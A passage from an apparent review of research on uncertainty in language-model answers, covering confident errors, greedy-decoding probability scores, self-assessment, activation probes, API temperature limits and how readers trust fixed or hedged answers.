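A model may also repeat a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly in another context. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia and search questions that a model got right in one greedy run and in all five samples at temperature 0.5. They then put the same questions in a different context and recorded the new greedy answers.

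One context was a message from a child who wants help with a school project. The other, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students taking a test that they only need to pass. Both contexts included a worked example with a correct answer. With these contexts, a model gave wrong answers to some questions that it had previously answered correctly six times out of six.

The researchers measured how certain the models were of these wrong answers by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. In the main results, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the "certain" side of the threshold.

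"Certain" is too strong a word for some of these errors. For the base version of Mistral 7B in the child's context, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, which about 20% of the wrong answers exceeded. Nearly half of the probability may still be on other tokens in such cases, and sampling would show that. The errors were harder to spot in the version trained to follow instructions, where about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

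The selection test is also fairly easy to pass. If a model gives the right answer 75% of the time at temperature 1 and the same wrong answer the other 25%, its greedy answer is right, and five samples at temperature 0.5 are all right 59% of the time. Some of the questions that the models "knew" may therefore have had a competing wrong answer from the beginning, and the new context might only have made that answer more likely than the right one.

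Still, the confident errors occurred on the same questions in both contexts more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured the overlap by dividing the number of questions that produced confident errors in both contexts by the number that did so in either. For the instruction-trained Mistral on trivia questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for equally large random selections from the model's errors. The pattern was similar for the other models. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion version, or slightly more so.

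Detection methods based on uncertainty missed many of these errors. Simhi and colleagues tried three such methods, and the one that measures the diversity of repeated samples missed the most. The published version of the study adds a probe-based method that does better on these cases than the existing ones.

Drawing more samples from the same prompt is a poor way to find such an error, because the context that caused it is still there. Asking the question again plainly, without the added context, would be more promising, since the models had answered these questions correctly that way. This check can also be done with greedy decoding, because two greedy runs with different contexts can disagree.

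### How reasoning affects confidence in wrong answers

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that four models that reason before answering still often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong. The models were from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They answered questions from five sets, including SimpleQA, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

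The four models looked well calibrated on questions where they scored above 90%, because a model that always reports high confidence will seem calibrated if it is nearly always right. On SimpleQA, where all four scored below 40%, they were clearly overconfident. Claude was the best calibrated overall.

The researchers then varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and the calibration error rose by more than accuracy did. This may be because a model can work out the answer to a scientific problem but not the year someone married.

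Mei and colleagues also looked separately at the questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. On these, confidence rose with the amount of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, the calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

Having a model look for mistakes in its own reasoning improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident. In one example, a model answered with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra in 1961. The right answer is 1969. In a new session, a model received the reasoning with instructions to find its flaws. It identified the date as a guess based on rough biographical details and lowered the confidence to 20%.

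These results concern stated confidence, which can differ greatly from how often a model gives an answer across repeated samples, as it did for most of the models Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested. A model that states 90% confidence in a wrong year might name five different years in ten samples. The results therefore don't show how many of the confident errors would have persisted across repeated samples.

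### Proposed causes

Researchers have several explanations for why a model would settle on a wrong answer, and have tested them to very different degrees.

Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training text could cause self-consistent errors, as in the earlier example of the painter whose false birthplace appears in most sources. They didn't test this, but propose controlled experiments for future work. Their overlap figure suggests that misconceptions aren't the whole explanation. Large models learn from much of the same public text, so if common misconceptions caused most of these errors, Llama should have repeated more than 9.6% of Qwen's. However, the low overlap could also be because the Llama model was five times as large and had learned the correct answer to many of the questions.

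The same researchers mention biases introduced by later, supervised training as another possible cause, also untested. Simhi and colleagues compared base models with instruction-trained versions of the same models and found higher certainty in the wrong answers of the instruction-trained versions. This is some evidence about later training in general, but each developer's training combines many steps, and the comparison can't show which of them is responsible.

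The role of context has the most direct support. Simhi and colleagues changed the text around a question and saw right answers become wrong, which shows that the context triggered those errors. Their result doesn't explain why the model then gave the new answer with such high certainty.

Mei and colleagues propose that when reasoning models work on hard problems, the distribution over tokens collapses toward the most likely path, which raises confidence without raising accuracy. They didn't measure this. The companies behind most of these models don't release token probabilities, so the study relied on the models' stated confidence. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often is consistent with the proposal, but also with other explanations, such as several lines of reasoning containing the same mistake.

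### When training itself concentrates the answers

Mei and colleagues also point out that the objectives of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, are generally not proper scoring rules. A proper scoring rule grades probabilities so that a forecaster does best by reporting its true beliefs.

The thousand painters, for whom the model's probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 are accurate, show why this matters. Ordinary training on text grades the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right city. The average grade is

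0.40 log p_1 + 0.35 log p_2 + 0.25 log p_3

and it is highest when the three probabilities are exactly 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Now suppose that a developer instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

0.40 p_1 + 0.35 p_2 + 0.25 p_3

which is highest when p_1 is 1 and the others are 0. The reward therefore pushes the model toward always naming its first-ranked city.

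Taken to its limit, this training would make the model answer "Lyon" in every sample at temperature 1, as it already does under greedy decoding. The model would still be right only 40% of the time, since the training would have added no information about the painter. Sampling could no longer recover the split between Lyon, Nice and Lille, because the answer distribution would no longer contain it.

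Training doesn't have to go that far in practice. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason with reinforcement learning, and how often it gave an answer still roughly matched how often that answer was correct on SimpleQA. But in the earlier comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues found that a model trained on preferences was worse calibrated than its base version, and the five commercial models of 2026 all had large gaps. Those models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so the gaps can't be attributed to it alone.

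Agreement between a model's samples is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the samples also agree on most of the questions the model gets wrong. Suppose two models are both right on 60% of questions, and a user draws ten samples per question from each. The figures in the table's first two columns are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Model | Right answers on which all samples agree | Wrong answers on which all samples agree | Chance that a unanimous answer is right | Share of errors that disagreement reveals |
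|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before concentration | 90% | 20% | 87% | 80% |
| After concentration | 99% | 80% | 65% | 20% |

Ten identical answers raise the chance of being right from 60% to 87% for the first model but only to 65% for the second. Disagreement is a stronger sign of error in the second model, whose most common answer is wrong 93% of the time when its samples differ, compared with 84% for the first. But the second model's samples differ on fewer than one question in ten. A user who has learned how much to trust ten matching answers from one model would have to test another model on questions with known answers before trusting its matching answers.

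## What a single greedy run still reveals about uncertainty

Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much computing as producing one answer, but a single greedy run already contains some of the same information. The output text doesn't show each token's probability, but the software can record it, usually as a natural logarithm. Two birthplace queries might both return "Lyon", with log probabilities of −0.01 and −0.92. Exponentiating these gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40. If the model is calibrated, a cataloguer could use this number alone to decide to enter the first birthplace and leave the second blank.

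Researchers have also asked models to judge their own answers and have looked for signs of uncertainty in the network's internal activations.

### The probability of the greedy text

When an answer has several tokens, their log probabilities add up. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, use the negative of this sum as an uncertainty score, which they call G-NLL (greedy negative log-likelihood):

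G-NLL = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the token that greedy decoding picks at step t. If the output is the single token "Lyon", with probability 0.40, its G-NLL is 0.92. In general, e^(−G-NLL) is the probability that sampling at temperature 1 would produce exactly the same text as greedy decoding.

An answer is at least as probable as any one of its wordings. If the greedy text has a probability of 0.99, its answer therefore has at least 99% of the total probability. Ten identical samples support a much weaker conclusion, that the answer probably has at least 74%. If the greedy text has a probability above one half, its answer must also be the most likely one, because all other answers combined have less than half.

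Someone who already has the answer "Lyon" needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. In a calibrated model, this is one minus the probability the model gives Lyon, however it divides the rest. Suppose the model gives Lyon 40% for each of two painters. For the first, it splits the other 60% evenly between Nice and Lille, and for the second, it gives sixty towns 1% each. The entropy is about 1.6 bits for the first painter and 4.5 bits for the second, although Lyon is equally likely to be wrong for both.

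Aichberger and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the theory of scoring rules. The logarithmic score gives entropy as the measure of uncertainty, which depends on the probabilities of all possible texts. The zero-one score depends only on whether the outcome matches the most likely text, and its measure of uncertainty is one minus that text's probability. Searching all possible texts for the most likely one is infeasible, so G-NLL uses the greedy text as an approximation. They tested this approximation in a simulation with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and texts of four tokens, which allows only 160,000 texts. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum probability, while estimates of entropy from samples varied widely.

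They then tested the score on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic and search questions. The table compares the score's average AUROC over the six models with that of discrete semantic entropy from ten samples.

| Answers | Grading | G-NLL, one greedy run | Semantic entropy, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | word overlap with the right answer | 0.83 | 0.81 |
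| Short phrases | by a language model | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences | by a language model | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The single run did slightly better on average, but changing the grading method moved the scores by about 0.1, far more than the gap between the two measures. G-NLL beat every sampling method in 13 of 18 comparisons, though its lead was statistically significant in only 5. For the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the best sampling method beat G-NLL in all three comparisons. The results support using one greedy run instead of ten samples to save computation, but they don't show that one run is generally better.

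The score works less well with a sampled text. A sampled answer to the painter question would score 0.92, 1.05 or 1.39 depending on the city sampled, although the model is equally uncertain each time. On TriviaQA, the greedy text's probability was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones than a sampled text's. Beam search improved the result only a little.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) applied G-NLL to function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Checking confidence before running such a command could prevent an irreversible mistake, such as a wrong money transfer. They tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Across all four task types combined, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.76 and semantic entropy 0.72. The number of tokens in the call, which they included as a check,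 had an AUROC of 0.61.

Ye and colleagues' version of semantic entropy counted two calls as the same only if the text matched exactly. Grouping calls that parse the same way improved it, so the real gap may be smaller. They conclude that sampling has no clear advantage for this task. Aichberger worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent evidence.

### How wording and length distort the score

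A low text probability can come from wording alone. Suppose a model gives Lyon a total probability of 0.99 but splits it among "Lyon" (0.50), "He was born in Lyon" (0.30) and "Lyon, France" (0.19). The greedy text then has a probability of 0.50, the same as a one-word answer that the model gives only half the time. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process audio, describes this as a general weakness of scores based on text probability. In the earlier example with three openings, the greedy text's probability of 0.22 is a warning, but it can't show that another answer has more than twice the greedy answer's total share. Asking for a single word or offering lettered options reduces the problem because it leaves the model fewer ways to phrase each answer.

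Length has a similar effect. If every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the whole text has a probability of only 13%. Its score of 2.0 is more than twice that of the one-token answer "Lyon" with a probability of 0.40, even though the model was nearly certain of each token.

A common remedy is to average over the tokens. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) gives the formula for perplexity, the usual averaged measure. For a greedy text of T tokens it becomes

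perplexity = exp(G-NLL / T)

A perplexity of 1 means that every token had a probability of 1. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the birthplace in a 200-token biography is a single token with a probability of 0.40, and every other token has 0.999. The average log probability is −0.006, which suggests more confidence than the −0.010 of the one-word answer "Lyon" at 0.99.

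Averaging also did worse than adding in most of the tests. In the function-call study, the average had an AUROC of 0.71 over all tasks, compared with 0.76 for the sum, although the average was slightly ahead on one of the four tasks. Ye and colleagues also tried counting only the tokens that carry meaning, which improved calibration but barely changed how well the score ranked the calls.

Function calls are short. For whole programs, the log probabilities of greedy text were misleading in the earlier tests by Hashimoto and colleagues.

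Choosing which tokens to score is even harder when a model reasons before answering. A score for the full text would include thousands of tokens, most of which have little to do with the final answer. Scoring only the final answer avoids this problem but leaves out uncertainty about which line of reasoning to follow.

### Which temperature the numbers refer to

Log probabilities are useful here only if the software computes them before it applies the temperature. If it computes them afterwards, a one-token "Lyon" with a probability of 0.40 would have a log probability of −0.92 at temperature 1, −0.77 at 0.5 and −0.24 at 0.1. At temperature zero, every greedy token would have a log probability of exactly 0, or a probability of 100%.

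Common services typically report log probabilities for temperature 1, but software for running open models can differ. The open-source server vLLM has a setting for whether to report them before or after applying the temperature. A user who is unsure can send the same question with a one-token answer at two temperatures and compare the log probabilities of one candidate answer. If they differ by more than rounding error, the software reports them after applying the temperature.

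A user who has the original values for all the options can also apply a different temperature without running the model again. Training on human feedback had left one of Anthropic's early assistants badly calibrated, but Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected its probabilities on three sets of questions. On a question with two options, this temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86%.

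### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also had models assess their own answers. After the model answers a question, a second prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability of option A is the score, which they call P(True):

P(True) = p(A | question, proposed answer, the two options)

This avoids the wording problem because the verdict is a single token, however many ways the answer could be phrased. It takes little extra computation, since the model reads a short prompt and generates almost nothing.

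"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. It measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

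A model may find its own wrong answer plausible for the same reasons that led it to give that answer. Models judged short answers better when the prompt also showed five of their own samples, drawn at temperature 1, so judging one answer alone seems to miss some of the information in the alternatives. Including them gives up the method's main advantage, which is that it doesn't require drawing extra samples.

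Later tests on other models have been less encouraging. Farquhar and colleagues found that asking the model did worse than semantic entropy. P(True) also did worse than semantic entropy on function calls, with an AUROC of 0.68. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. On one question set, P(True) scored 52 on a measure of ranking, compared with 77 for semantic entropy and 60 for the probability the model stated in words. The model's small size may explain part of this, because Kadavath and colleagues found that self-assessment usually improved as models grew.

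The 2022 study also tested whether success could be predicted before the model answered. The researchers had the model answer each training question 30 times, then trained an added output to predict the share of correct answers. This prediction is called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". After training on trivia, the largest model could distinguish new trivia questions it usually answered correctly from the others with an AUROC of 0.86. On story completion the AUROC was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.85 when the training included that task. Good predictions therefore depended heavily on having suitable training questions with known answers.

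### Reading the spread from internal activations

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict disagreement between samples instead of correctness, which removed the need for known answers. For each training question, they ran the model greedily and saved its activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes at a given token. They then sampled ten answers at temperature 1, calculated their semantic entropy and labeled it high or low. They chose the cutoff that kept the scores in each group closest to that group's average.

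The probe is a simple formula fitted to these pairs of activations and labels:

p(high) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. Training requires ten samples per question, but afterwards a single greedy run is enough to estimate whether samples for a new question would disagree.

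Across several models and four question sets, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well with activations from the last token of the prompt. A model's activations can therefore contain information about the spread of its answers before greedy decoding picks the first token.

The highest scores partly reflect the type of question. The life-science dataset BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for disagreement. Kossen and colleagues think a probe could score well there just by detecting the yes-or-no format.

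They tested for such shortcuts by adding a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions, which had been around 0.9 for most questions, also fell, although it had never seen questions with passages. A probe that reacted to the presence of any passage would have behaved the same way, so this evidence alone isn't conclusive. In the P(IK) experiments, Kadavath and colleagues also tried incorrect and distracting hints and found that the predictions responded appropriately.

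The probes were worse at detecting wrong answers than semantic entropy calculated from ten sampled answers. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses such probes to check answers based on retrieved documents, cites a loss of about 10% in precision. Probes trained on whether answers were correct are a more direct comparison. The two types of probe were within about three percentage points of each other in AUROC on the kinds of questions used in training, but the semantic entropy probes were 2 to 11 points better on new kinds of questions.

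Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations than correctness is, because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. However, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy learns to label a question's entropy "low" whenever the samples agree, even if they all repeat the same error. *LProp* (2026), a November study of AI agents, compares a semantic entropy probe with its own method, which it trains on answer errors instead.

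### Who can still use these signals

Each of these methods needs more than the text of an answer, which is all that users of several leading commercial models now get. *SENECA* calls methods that use token probabilities "grey-box" and those that need only text "black-box". Probes need more access than either, because they use the network's activations.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for log probabilities unless reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists "low" as the lowest reasoning level, and its *Changelog* (2026) states that Astra has supported neither custom temperatures nor log probabilities since its release in September. Log probabilities are still available from the models that can run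 without reasoning, but they describe only how a model answers in that mode. The same model might spread its answers quite differently when it reasons.

Anthropic has rejected any temperature other than the default since Claude Opus 4.7. It tells developers who used a temperature of zero for repeatable output that the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave the temperature out for these models, whose reasoning is always on. The default appears to be 1, since AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation says the previous version's temperature must be 1.0 or unset on AWS.

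Outside users of these models can't request a greedy run, so their main option is repeated sampling, and a fixed temperature of 1 suits that purpose. Each sample includes its own reasoning, so repeated samples can reveal disagreements that the log probability of one final answer would not show.

The disadvantage of repeated runs is their cost. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, including reasoning, so a 2,000-token run costs 8 cents and ten cost 80 cents. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million, ten such runs cost a dollar.

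Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can use every method. They can start with a greedy run and, only if the text's probability is low, draw more samples to find out whether the model is unsure of the answer or only of the wording.

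## Whether a fixed answer makes readers overconfident

Most people who use a language model see only an answer, without repeated samples or log probabilities. If they doubt the answer, the easiest check is to ask again. At temperature zero, the second answer will usually match the first.

The argument is that a fixed answer makes readers overconfident because they take repetition as a sign of reliability, even though temperature zero produces repetition whatever the model's probabilities are.

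The second step is the best established because it follows from how greedy decoding works, apart from the variation that rounding causes. The other two are about how people behave, so they need evidence from experiments with readers.

Repetition is often a reasonable sign of reliability. Two witnesses who agree are more convincing than one if they haven't consulted each other, and matching samples at temperature 1 are evidence too. In the earlier invented example, where a model is right on 60% of questions, ten matching samples raised the chance of a right answer to 87%. Ten matching greedy runs leave the chance at about 60%, because greedy runs match on nearly every question. Someone who applied the 87% figure to them would be 27 percentage points too confident.

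### What readers do when answers agree or conflict

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, and the wrong passages named Germany. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages, answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability on a seven-point scale. The researchers edited and paraphrased one right and one wrong passage from ChatGPT so they could show every combination of right and wrong passages in every order.

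People whose passages conflicted rated the AI's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower than people whose passages agreed, after adjustment for other factors. Conflict also made them less likely to adopt the AI's answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the answer given in most of their passages, counting only those whose first answer was different.

| Passages shown | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one | Switched from the right answer to the wrong one |
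|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, with one disagreeing | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When the passages didn't conflict, 95% of these participants switched, whether the AI was right or wrong. When one of three passages disagreed, 70% did.

These results only partly support the first step of the argument. Conflict lowered people's reliance on the AI, but agreement didn't noticeably raise it. Of the people who read a single passage, 14 of 15 switched, compared with 40 of 42 who read two or three that agreed. One passage had already persuaded nearly everyone, so repetition could add very little. Some participants did count answers, though. One who saw three passages explained, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

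The switching figures may also overstate how much people believed the AI. The final answer came from a comprehension question about the passages, so some participants may have reported what they had read without believing it. Most participants probably had no firm belief to give up, since only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed the right country.

Seeing a conflict between passages seems to have made people read more carefully. Several participants wrote that the differences made them stop and think again. Average comprehension scores were similar with and without conflict. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were right, conflict between two passages improved comprehension, but conflict among three had no significant effect.

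The experiment differs in two ways from asking a greedy model the same question again. Participants saw the passages together, without having to request them, and the passages that agreed were paraphrases, whereas a greedy model usually repeats its answer word for word. Readers might find an exact copy just as reassuring as a paraphrase, or they might recognize it as the same text and ignore it.

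### How much confidence a single answer inspires

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a single answer from its text. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen letter, and for short trivia questions it was P(True), the model's rating of its own answer.

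The researchers compared how well the two kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for the 122 participants who saw ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of that overestimate could come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the questions correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Readers used to better performance would have overestimated accuracy on this set even if they judged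 ordinary answers well. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, because both were judging the same answers.

The other 179 participants saw answers that the researchers had varied in wording and length. Some answers began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure". The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine. Readers trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

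Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

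The study is good evidence that people trust a single answer too much, but it doesn't show how repeating a question affects that trust, because nobody could ask a question twice. The researchers used temperature 0 for the multiple-choice answers and 0.7 for the short answers. Readers did about equally badly in both settings, but the models and question types also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of temperature.

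Neither of these studies was designed to vary the temperature. In a direct test, participants would ask the same questions several times and report their confidence after each reply. Half of the participants would get greedy answers, and the other half would get samples at temperature 1. Until someone runs such a test, the third step of the argument is a plausible prediction without direct support.

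### The part played by wording

An answer can be fixed without being phrased as certain. Greedy decoding could return "Lyon" every time, or it could return "It may have been Lyon, but I'm not sure" every time, and the two answers would leave readers with very different impressions.

People interpret expressions of uncertainty fairly consistently. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was. Individual estimates varied, but across the group, more confident phrases received higher probabilities. A hedge can therefore be useful to readers, provided the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

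Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether models do this. They had each model answer factual questions with greedy decoding, and then drew 20 more answers to each question. They calculated the model's confidence in its greedy answer A from how many of the k samples contradicted it:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k

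They also had another language model estimate how likely a reader would think A was, judging only by the wording. They call this the answer's decisiveness, dec(A). An answer with a single claim then gets the score

faithfulness = 1 − |dec(A) − conf(A)|

In the painter question, about 12 of 20 samples would contradict "Lyon", so the confidence is 0.40. An unhedged "Lyon" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is 0.40. If readers took a hedged version to mean that Lyon had an even chance of being right, the faithfulness would be 0.90. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the painter's real birthplace, so a wrong answer can get a perfect score.

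A simple average of these scores would favor models whose samples rarely disagree, because they can score well without hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, averaged the scores within each group, and gave every group equal weight. The table shows the range of the resulting score, called cMFG, for five GPT and Gemini models on two sets of questions.

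| Instruction to the model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in at most one sentence | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Give a less specific answer if unsure | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Hedge the answer if unsure | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Hedge if unsure, with four worked examples | 0.52 | 0.63 |

With the plain instruction, none of the models hedged, even when their samples often contradicted the answer. When asked to hedge, they sometimes did, but their hedges were only weakly related to their confidence. They hedged some answers that their samples supported and didn't hedge others that their samples contradicted. The highest score, 0.70, came from Gemini Ultra on questions about mostly obscure subjects, and adding worked examples lowered it to 0.53.

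Even the 0.70 is a weak result. The researchers use 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence, which is the score a model gets by stating every answer flatly. But a model that hedged every answer as an even bet would score 0.75, because confidence levels spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5, and the score is one minus that distance. Such a model would beat every result in the table without helping readers tell which answers to doubt. The weak relation between hedges and confidence is therefore better evidence than the scores.

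The program that judges decisiveness may also make mistakes. Belem and colleagues found that when language models interpret someone else's hedge, their own knowledge of whether the statement is true influences them much more than it does people. This could affect the scores for hedged answers, but it hardly matters for the main finding that the models used no hedges by default.

Greedy decoding could remove hedges that sampling would sometimes show. If a model begins its reply with "Lyon" 60% of the time and "Probably Lyon" 40% of the time, greedy decoding always gives the answer without the hedge. If "Probably Lyon" were more likely, greedy decoding would always hedge. Yona and colleagues scored only greedy answers, so their results don't show how often either effect occurs.

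Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more certain than their probabilities justify, though they tested neither. One is training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer detailed and persuasive explanations. The other is that a model generates its explanation after committing to an answer, so the explanation is likely to support that answer. The second reason fits the earlier example of the misidentified actress, where the model became almost certain of a wrong name once it had written it.

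### Asking a model to describe its own answer distribution

A model could also list other possible answers. For the painter question, it might reply, "Most likely Lyon, but it could also be Nice or Lille." *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 open models could write summaries like this that matched their own sampled answers.

Their measure is based on filling in missing words. The researchers draw 50 answers from the model at temperature 1 to represent its answer distribution. They then sample another answer, remove one word and ask a second model to predict it, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. A summary scores worse if it leaves out an answer the model often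 gives, adds one it doesn't give, or gets the proportions wrong.

They compared ordinary greedy decoding with three other methods. In the first, they asked the model to summarize all possible answers. In the second, they asked it to reason about the possibilities before summarizing them. In the third, they drew real samples from the model, put them in the prompt and asked it to summarize those. The table shows each method's average score across three sets of factual questions, multiplied by 1,000.

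| Model | Greedy answer | Asked to summarize | Reasoned, then summarized | Summarized 20 real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4, 14 billion parameters | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking these four models for a summary worked no better than using the greedy answer, and usually worked worse. Neither additional training nor using models trained to reason solved the problem. The models could write summaries in the right format, but often listed possibilities that didn't appear in their own samples.

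The greedy answer is hard to beat because it is an ideal summary whenever all the samples agree, which happened on about half of the questions for the Qwen model. In a closer look at that model, the greedy answer hid several competing answers on 46% of the questions. On 36%, the summaries written after reasoning expressed doubt even though the samples agreed.

Summarizing real samples worked much better, about as well as people summarizing the same kind of material. The models could therefore describe the spread when given the samples, but not reliably without them. Producing a summary from ten samples took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a greedy answer.

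Kirchhof and colleagues also asked people which of two summaries better described ten samples, and their measure agreed with the majority almost as well as the individual raters agreed with one another. This supports the measure, but it doesn't show that readers trust an answer more appropriately after seeing such a summary, because the raters saw the samples and judged only how well the summary matched them.

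Other researchers have focused on how models hedge a single answer. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested many models and prompts and found that the models' wording largely failed to match their confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the comparison to the individual steps of a model's reasoning.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put typical scores for current models between 0.5 and 0.7 and argue that the problem is solvable. Unlike judging whether an answer is true, predicting whether repeated samples would contradict it requires information only about the model, not about the world. SelfReflect's results show that a model may have this information somewhere in its network and still be unable to report it when asked.

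One proposal is that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. At temperature zero, a model almost always gives the same answer again, so by this definition it could claim confidence in almost any answer. The definition is useful only if "asked again" means sampled again at a nonzero temperature, and a reader who can get only temperature-zero answers can't check the claim.

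### How much of the problem is due to determinism

A single random sample also shows only one answer. Someone who asks once about the painter and reads "Nice" doesn't see that the model could also have answered "Lyon" or "Lille", and someone who gets the greedy "Lyon" doesn't see the alternatives either. The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments also saw only one answer, so their overconfidence came from its persuasiveness, and random sampling alone would not have prevented it.

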